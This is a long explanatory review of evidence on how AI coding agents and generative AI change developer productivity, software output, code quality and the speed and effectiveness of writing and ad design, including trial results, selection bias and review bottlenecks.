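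The METR (2026) trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories and included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain either saving.

The larger problem is that the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing from the data. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The true average saving is 30%. In the trial, a coin flip decides whether each task is done with AI or by hand, so the developer leaves out 20 of the 40 to avoid having to do them by hand. The average saving on the remaining 80 tasks is 22.5%. If a second developer has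 the same amount of work and AI would halve the time on all of it, the true average for the pair is 40%. But if the second developer refuses to take part, the trial still measures 22.5%.

More developers than before declined to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had not submitted some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

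The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably added to the problem. A developer who expects to lose a lot of time without AI might accept that for $150 but not for $50, so the cut would have driven away the keenest AI users first. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI mattered more. Either way, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster reflects who took part and which tasks they submitted, as well as better tools.

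Some participants also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on tasks that were harder than expected, the average time for finished tasks without AI would be too low, and AI would look less useful than it was.

Parallel agents made it hard to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a developer starts an agent on one task, works on a second task for 40 minutes, and then spends 20 minutes checking the agent's work. The first task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Reporting the hour understates the time saved. Reporting 20 minutes is fairer, but few people can work out such figures accurately after a day of switching between tasks.

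A few problems could make the estimate too high or too low. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed with and without AI, and time per task does not measure quality.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time saving, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The lower-bound conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

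*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and offers some support for METR's view. It estimates a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. If that difference is real, developers could tell to some extent where AI would help, and the tasks they held back would have raised the average saving. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it widened the difference, and reports no confidence intervals.

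TFD also roughly estimates what the missing data could add. If half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled the cases with the largest savings, the overall time saving would be about 20%. These assumptions are deliberately generous, and the estimate relies heavily on the one developer with the largest estimated saving, 25%. It shows that selection could have hidden a moderate effect, but it cannot rule out a much larger one because nobody timed the developers who stayed away.

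### Trials that people will agree to join

To get round the problem, METR has considered running shorter trials and paying developers more. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none, which would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. However, even more people might refuse to join if they risked losing AI altogether, and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect. A third option is to give everyone the same task, as Peng did.

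METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot of this last design. Participants were randomly assigned Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model). The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast. Comparing two models avoids the need to recruit people willing to work without AI, but it measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one. The task is also very different from web development.

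### New code, old code and experience

The trials differ in the tools they tested, in the age of the code and in how well the developers knew it.

| Trial | Tools | Code | Familiarity with it | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Small new program | None | −56% |
| Cui and colleagues | Weaker than GPT-4 | Everyday company work | High | About −21%, if pull requests stayed the same size |
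| Paradis and colleagues | Unnamed | Set task | Low | −21% |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 | Large, mature projects | Five years on average | +19% |
| METR, returning developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents | Their own projects | High | −18%, probably too small a saving |
| METR, new developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents | More varied, some small or new | High | −4%, probably too small a saving |

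The first four rows fit the conjecture that AI helps on new code and hinders on old code. But the trials also differed in their tools and participants, and Michels and colleagues, who proposed the conjecture, acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test it. The last two rows don't fit it well. METR recruited its new developers from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups may also have withheld different tasks from the study.

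Comparisons within a single trial are more informative, because the tools stay the same. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks that developers rated as more familiar, and on those they said would require little looking up. They collected these ratings only in the second half of the study, so the evidence is moderate at best. The developers' own accounts are consistent with this finding. One who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when a developer saves a commit) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

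The same logic may explain why less experienced people tend to gain more. Becker and colleagues report this pattern across earlier studies of generative AI, including Peng's. A beginner has more to look up and is less likely to already have a better solution in mind. Beginners with AI improve more on their own earlier speed, but they don't necessarily outperform experts.

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compared 62 people who worked with AI and 14 who worked without it. They had 25 minutes for set Python and Java tasks involving databases and connections to other software. A larger share of the AI group completed each part of the work, although many people in both groups struggled to get everything right. Because only 14 people worked without AI, a few weak programmers among them could account for much of the gap.

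If Peng's result holds for the plumber's five-page site, a 56% saving on the code would be a smaller share of the whole job. If six of the ten hours go on code, AI saves 3.4 hours, or 34% of the total, unless it also speeds up the briefing and the revisions. Repairing an old site is harder to compare with a trial. The conditions are closer to those in METR's first trial if the freelancer built the site. If someone else did, the code is unfamiliar, and AI may at least help the freelancer navigate it.

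Most of these trials also leave out the time spent reviewing code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that review times rose when companies adopted agents.

### How far to trust self-reports

Most claims about AI's effect on working speed are based on people's own estimates. METR's first trial is a rare case where researchers could compare such estimates with measured times for the same people. The developers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and their tasks with AI took about 56% longer than they had forecast, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*.

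The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. They misjudged only the difference that AI would make. That difference is hard to observe because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, and work that takes less effort may also feel faster. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, which would mean that people's estimates have improved since. No later trial has tested this on the same scale.

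METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. This gap may arise because people use AI for extra tasks that they would not have bothered to do by hand. For example, a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days could accurately report a large speedup even if the dashboard had little value.

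Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents each claimed, on at least two questions, that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could examine public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

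These results don't justify subtracting 40 points from every self-report, because that gap came from 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A developer who turns down $50 an hour rather than work without AI is better evidence that AI is valuable than a survey answer, because refusing costs the developer money. But the refusal doesn't measure speed, since most developers in the first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down.

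Such mistakes are expensive for freelancers who charge a fixed price. Suppose a freelancer who wants to earn $100 an hour believes AI will cut a ten-hour job by 20%, and quotes $800. If AI instead makes the job 19% longer, it takes 11.9 hours and the freelancer earns $67 an hour.

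## How much of the extra code becomes finished software?

Before customers can use new code, someone has to check it, fit it into the rest of the project and release it. AI has sped up writing code far more than these later stages. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, using data from 2022 to March 2026 that cover all three generations of AI coding tool. They found that developers who adopted the tools made up to 180% more commits but published only about 30% more releases.

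The table shows how much each developer's weekly output rose, on average, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
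| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The last column adds estimates from different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from developers who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody observed one group going from no AI to all three tools, so the 180% total is right only if the gains from each tool add together.

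These counts are also imperfect measures of output. Agents tend to write wordier code than people do, which inflates the line count. "Projects" are the repositories a developer worked on that week, which may not be new products. A release may be only a small update. The release count could also miss real gains, because a team that publishes a new version every month would put its extra code into larger releases rather than more of them.

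The effect on releases also varied by tool among agents that work beside the developer. Adopting Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimated effects of GitHub's agent and Codex were close to zero. The people who chose Claude Code may have been more skilled, so the difference does not show that it is the better tool.

### How far to trust the matching

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from a year earlier who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, then compared their output. Before adoption, the two groups' output moved in parallel on every measure in the table, which suggests that the pairs were well chosen. However, anything else that changed between the two years could affect the estimate.

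The main risk is that people adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would inflate its estimated effect, so the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Adopters of GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed a short burst of activity and no lasting gain. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, were still making 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Docker itself may have made them more productive, so 23% is a cautious upper limit on the bias. Subtracting all of it from the 109% gain for agents that work beside the developer would still leave 86%.

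The sample also covers only public projects, and in November 2025 it included 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. Those people did 73% of their work with the agent in public projects, so the data describe them fairly well. But these users may differ from developers who work only on private projects, which include most commercial websites.

To calculate a percentage change in releases, the researchers had to drop most of the sample, because most people had not released anything in the weeks before adoption. This excluded anyone who published their first program with AI's help.

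These averages overstate the rise in total output because less active developers had larger percentage increases. When developers worked alongside agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active quarter.

### The human bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the stages that still depend on people hold back the whole process. Each stage, from lines of code up to a release, combines the output of the previous stage with new work, such as reviewing the code or deciding what to include. AI can double the code that reaches a reviewer without giving the reviewer more time to check it.

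The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is near zero, the inputs have to come in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. If it is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce review. Suppose AI multiplies the code input by A while human effort stays the same. Output at the next stage is then multiplied by

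G = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight θ is the percentage by which output rises, at the starting point, when the code input rises by one percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights for code and human effort (θ = 0.5), chosen for illustration, doubling the code input gives

G = [0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

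Output rises by 21%. As A grows without limit, A⁻³ shrinks to zero and only the human term remains:

G = 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Even an unlimited supply of free code would therefore raise output by only 26%. The next table shows how this limit changes under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Code input doubles | Unlimited code input |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, equal weights | +21% | +26% |
| σ = 0.25, weight on code 0.75 | +43% | +59% |
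| σ = 0.5, equal weights | +33% | +100% |
| σ = 0.25, equal weights, 50% more human effort | +68% | +89% |

The second row uses the weight Demirer and colleagues estimated. They chose σ and θ to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete affects only the first stage. Applying the formula five times, starting from the 228% rise in lines of code, gives predicted gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36% measured), 19% for pull requests (11% measured), 13% for projects (14% measured) and 9% for releases (10% measured).

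The match is close, but the researchers chose the two parameters to fit those same five numbers, and they describe the exercise as suggestive. Teams that release on a fixed schedule could produce a similar pattern without a shortage of reviewers. The model also holds human effort at each stage constant, but a developer who saves three hours on writing code could spend them on review.

That kind of shift is one way to loosen the limit, as the last row shows. Eastwood reports in the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to use smaller teams and move people to the later stages. Better AI could also write code that needs less checking, or do some of the checking itself. Agents already seem to help beyond the first stage. When Demirer and colleagues applied the autocomplete parameters to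 agents that work beside the developer, the model predicted far smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than they had measured.

A bottleneck is partly good for workers. If review limits output, extra code makes each hour of review more valuable, and employers will want more reviewers as long as they can sell the extra software. Developers whose main skill is writing routine code have less to gain.

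### One company's order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

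The order itself had little immediate effect, and output approached the target only in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, kept rising as they continued to use it, and had about doubled after nine months.

The engineers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer roughly doubled, and bug fixes rose by slightly more. These figures don't measure how much the new features were worth to customers.

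#### A favourable case

He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. The company they studied paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment with them. By April 2026, it was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or roughly $19 per pull request, up from $42 a month per developer in July 2025.

It also had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. This fits the conjecture that AI helps more with new code, and may partly explain why METR's first trial found a slowdown on mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

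#### An uncertain effect

Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. Comparing each developer with their own past removes that difference, but heavy use may still be partly a result of high output, because people who finish more work also build up more AI-written code.

The estimate depends on the method. In the basic model, adoption raised output by an average of 42%. Comparing developers only with colleagues in the same month reduces this to 22%. Two methods designed for cases where people adopt at different times give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level.

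The estimates differ because output rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026. The more cautious methods count most of that rise as growth that would have happened without AI. He et al. think this understates an effect that grows with use. They prefer an estimate of a 46% gain at the level of use reached in April 2026. They are confident that AI raised output, but less sure by how much.

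New models also came out during those months. The researchers could not separate the effect of these models from that of growing experience, because a made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

#### Twice as much to review

The company's monthly pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer doubled, as the weak-link model predicts, and the company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

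People also reviewed code less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without commenting as before. After the order, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developers' other pull requests of similar size.

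The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed roughly flat, falling slightly, but the number of reversals rose because the total volume tripled. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results don't rule out a slow decline, because confusing code can stay in place for years without anyone reversing it.

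The company eased its bottleneck by using AI in code review. This probably helped it reach the target, but it also left about a third of the changes without human review.

### Code quality

An earlier study involving some of the same researchers found clearer signs of damage. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare 806 open-source projects that started using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it.

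In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise. The gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by an average of 29%, and the number of commits barely changed.

The effects on quality lasted. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Projects that accumulated more warnings and complexity then added less code in later months, so slower work later may have offset some of the early gain in speed. That slowdown would matter less for a five-page website that nobody plans to extend than for an online shop that changes every month.

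The study's automated warnings include false alarms. The researchers identified Cursor projects by their settings files, which show that somebody tried the tool but not how much the team used it. Projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools, so the results show the effect of adding Cursor to whatever people already had.

The short-lived gain in speed also conflicts with Demirer and colleagues' finding that gains lasted for at least 30 weeks. But the Cursor study followed projects, while Demirer and colleagues followed individuals across all their public work. Most of the Cursor projects also started with weaker models. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among the earliest adopters of Claude Code levelled off in mid-2025, then jumped after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November.

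Code from later agents looks better, at least on the tasks people gave them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects before late November 2025. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs, and less likely on some measures. But developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are easier to get right, so the result is more relevant to routine digital work than to software development in general.

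### What a merged pull request measures

Much of the evidence on agents comes from counting pull requests. One of the largest studies, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), comes from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. It tracked 16,223 of the company's engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. It compared each engineer's output in weeks of heavy Copilot use with their output in weeks without it, controlling for time spent coding and using a web browser. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the heavy-use weeks.

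Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gain in pull requests among engineers who used Copilot. The largest gain, 70%, was in pull requests that changed seven or more files, so engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Team deadlines were probably not the cause, because an engineer's Copilot use predicted almost no change in their teammates' output. Using Copilot in Word or Outlook was not linked to a similar gain.

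The researchers could not rule out that some weeks bring more suitable work. An engineer building a clear, familiar feature might use Copilot more and finish more pull requests than one hunting for an obscure bug, even if both work the same number of hours.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found a similar gain of 39% in merged pull requests at organisations that started using Cursor's agent, according to a summary on the website Plushcap. More experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code, and the trade publication LeadDev reports that they were also more likely to ask it for plans and explanations. This does not necessarily conflict with Demirer and colleagues' finding that less active developers gained most, because a very experienced developer may be inactive on GitHub and developers who accept more code may not gain more from it.

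A merged pull request shows that someone accepted a change, often the person who proposed it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) analysed agents' pull requests in popular public projects from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers or automated systems merged more than half of the successful requests within six minutes of being opened. Successful requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

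Differences between projects explained about two fifths of the variation in how long an agent's pull request stayed open, even after Russo controlled for the agent and the type of change. A high merge rate may therefore reflect a project's relaxed rules rather than the quality of the agent's code.

#### The 19-day suspension

The problem is most serious in a study of developers who lost access to their best model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 percentage points lower on a test of fixing problems in existing software. Because the government set the dates, developers did not choose when to switch.

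*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Around five other model upgrades, the merge rate of developers who switched changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Neither change was statistically significant.

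This is only weak evidence that better models bring no benefit. Fable 5 users were already merging 93% of their pull requests before the model came out, so it could have raised that rate by at most about 7 points. A gain of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would be more than half of that maximum.

In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, the developers who opened them had merged 95%. They may have asked the agent for corrections until they were satisfied. If so, a better model would have saved them some rounds of correction without changing whether they merged the result. The merge rate also doesn't measure volume, so a developer who goes from merging 9 out of 10 pull requests to merging 18 out of 20 has doubled their output at the same merge rate.

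Hua's count of merged pull requests per week around six model upgrades is a better test. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. A large jump in the first week is therefore unlikely, but a gain of 5% or 10% is possible. One week also gives developers little time to try harder projects.

The comparison around the suspension was even weaker, because developers used Fable 5 for only 27% of their pull requests once it was available again. Every developer had a capable model throughout, so the study cannot show what they would have produced without AI.

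Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a better model would add little until developers gave it harder work. Some evidence suggests they do this over time. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Cursor's Melas-Kyriazi, describes research with Sarkar on 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Demirer and colleagues report that developers sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages a week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with the largest increases on complex tasks. But more messages do not necessarily lead to more finished software.

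### More apps, but not more use

Releases measure only what developers produce. To see what people use, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data on new software from four online marketplaces. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New apps on Google Play, after a long decline to about 42,000 a month in early 2025, recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

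The timing fits the spread of coding agents, but without a comparison group, other causes are possible. Some developers may have been responding to demand for apps with AI features. The growth in Chrome extensions also began in 2024, before agents were common. Demirer and colleagues suggest that extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have helped.

Use did not grow with supply. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, while Chrome's fell, continuing an earlier decline. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. A later section covers the surge in the supply of books and stock images.

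The extra apps may be worse, perhaps because AI makes it easy to publish untested ideas. Or they may be as good as earlier ones but compete for the same limited attention. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either would limit how much human work the extra software supports, because an app that nobody uses brings in no money to pay designers or developers.

Three months may also be too short for a new app to find its users, and the data include only about a year of apps from the period of coding agents. Ratings and downloads measure value only crudely, especially for free apps. The four marketplaces exclude websites, software that companies build for themselves and most of what businesses buy from freelancers. A booking app that a plumber commissions for twenty regular customers would probably count as a failure by this measure, even if it saved the plumber an hour of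 phone calls every day.

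## How does AI change the speed and quality of writing and design work?

Generative AI makes short writing tasks much faster, and graders usually prefer the results. Its effects on business outcomes, such as clicks or sales, are less consistent.

The usual baseline is an experiment from early 2023, reported in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023). Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers and grant writers, two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a short report. After the first task, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

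On the second task, people who were not offered ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those who were offered it took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and their grades were 18% higher. Both figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people offered it did not use it and 10% to 20% of the others used it anyway. The grades are a rough measure, since three people graded each piece and the correlation between their scores was only 0.44.

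The participants added little to ChatGPT's text. A third of those offered it said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited it spent an average of 3.3 minutes doing so, and those who edited longer did not tend to get higher grades. Their work scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. A client with the same brief could therefore have produced work of similar quality without hiring anyone.

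But Noy and Zhang had already written the brief, and they acknowledge that the tasks suited a chatbot. The tasks called for clear, fairly generic writing and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about specifics such as their customers and products.

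### Stronger and weaker writers

Without ChatGPT, people who wrote well on the first task tended to write well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. With ChatGPT, the correlation fell to 0.14. People with low first grades improved by one or two points, while people with high grades kept them and saved about ten minutes.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar pattern in fiction. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty scores by 8.1% and usefulness scores by 9.0%. Usefulness included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Novelty rose by 10.7% among the writers who did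 worst on an earlier test of creativity, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

AI narrows the gap in what people produce without making them equally skilled. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI reduced the gap between more and less educated people, but the gap was still there in a follow-up exercise without AI. Clients see only the output, so a shop owner who gets similar copy from a good writer and a mediocre one has less reason to pay the good writer more.

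The quality of the work also depends on how people use AI. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write ads, then measured the ads' clicks on social media. Some people used AI as a ghostwriter that produced most of the text, and others as a sounding board that commented on their own drafts. The AI's comments improved the non-experts' ads and brought them closer to the experts' ads in quality. Ghostwriting had no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse, apparently because the experts stayed too close to the AI's first version.

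*How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment on employees' ideas. Tulane University's Freeman Magazine reports that ChatGPT helped only employees who planned how to use it, reflected on the results and adjusted their approach.

### Ads tested on real audiences

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied how people made ads and how many clicks the ads got. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an AI agent, without telling them which. Participants had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones with DALL-E 3. Only people could submit an ad.

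People working with the agent each produced 50% more ads than people working in human pairs. The totals imply about 5.8 ads per person with the agent and 3.8 per person in a human pair. Together, a human pair still made more ads, about 7.7, so the agent made up for only part of the second person's output. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the agent added to what one person could do.

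Raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of ad had similar click rates, with a 95% interval for the difference from roughly 6% fewer clicks for the human-AI ads to 4% more. An extra point for text was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so the improvement in text would correspond to about 1% more. The participants were members of the public, so the result is a better guide to what a shop owner could do with AI than to what a designer could.

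#### AI images against human images

Comparisons of AI and human-made images have produced conflicting results. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) used records from the advertising platform Taboola from the summer of 2023, when it launched a free image generator based on Stable Diffusion 2. AI images had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human-made images. But advertisers chose when to use the tool, so the researchers also compared ads that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. The advantage disappeared in this comparison, where the interval for the difference ran from roughly 19% fewer clicks for AI images to 6% more. AI images did better than human-made ones only when they did not look AI-generated.

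Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura got much better results from a more elaborate system, which combined an image generator with two models that predicted which pictures would attract clicks and which would suit the brand. In a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, its pictures had an average click rate of 0.98%, against 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026). AI pictures chosen for their looks alone reached 0.78%, so some of the gain came from predicting clicks. A designer with the same predictions might have closed part of the gap. Eighteen months later, the AI pictures had a click rate of 3.38%, only slightly ahead of the 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign.

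NYU Stern reports that researchers at New York University and Emory University found that ads created entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while using AI to modify the experts' ads made no significant difference. But *AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026), a study of 3,000 US consumers, found that AI ads did worse even when people could not tell the two kinds apart.

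These studies used different AI systems and compared them with different people, so they don't support a single figure for AI's effect on ads. Taboola's study has the broadest sample, with 202 advertisers, but it used the oldest image generator. The Instagram result is the largest, but it comes from one company.

### Product descriptions and marketing messages

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on routine copy. It analyses randomised experiments on millions of customers of a large online retailer that sells to more than 100 countries. For a week in December 2023, shoppers in each of five language groups looked at products from a set of about 45,000. Half saw the existing product pages, and half saw the same pages with AI-written descriptions added.

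The AI text raised sales by 2.1% (interval from about 0.4% to 3.7%) and cut the order return rate by 3.9%. But nearly half of the retailer's own products previously had little or no description, so the experiment mostly measured the value of adding text and cannot show whether AI's descriptions would sell more than a copywriter's. The retailer would probably never have paid anyone to write many of these descriptions.

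The retailer's staff used to spend several hours a month writing a few dozen marketing notifications for phones. AI produced nearly 2.7 million versions. The share of people who bought something rose by 3%, but the 1.6% rise in sales was not statistically significant. Only about 40% of the people in the AI group received an AI message, which would have diluted the effect.

AI did worse at rewriting sellers' product titles for Google ads. Sales were 4.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and the ads got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model, which wasn't trained for this kind of advertising, left out keywords that shoppers search for. A person who knows the trade might have kept them.

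*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes another case of AI writing more versions than a person could. AI ads tailored to each search keyword got 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on desktop computers than generic ads. The search engine also showed the tailored ads more often, so the share of viewers who clicked barely changed.

### Loss of variety

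Better individual pieces can still add up to a duller market. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. If the two lists are a and b, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. With scores multiplied by 100, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the others by 0.87 points, and access to five ideas raised it by 0.72. Both increases are modest, at about a tenth of the range among stories that people wrote alone.

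Ju and Aral also found that ads by people working with the agent were more alike, especially when people let it do more of the writing. People who kept their messages to the agent focused on the task did not show this loss of variety. But participants chose how to communicate, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Each writer benefits from using AI even if readers end up with a narrower range of writing, so no single writer has much reason to stop. How much this similarity matters depends on the job. A plumber may not mind a website that resembles other plumbers' sites, but an advertiser pays to stand out. Both experiments also gave many people the same model and similar instructions, which probably made their work more alike than work for real clients with different products would be.

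### Where the time goes

As with code, when drafting is faster, briefing the AI and checking its work take up a larger share of the job. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages, so they spent more of their effort on instructions.

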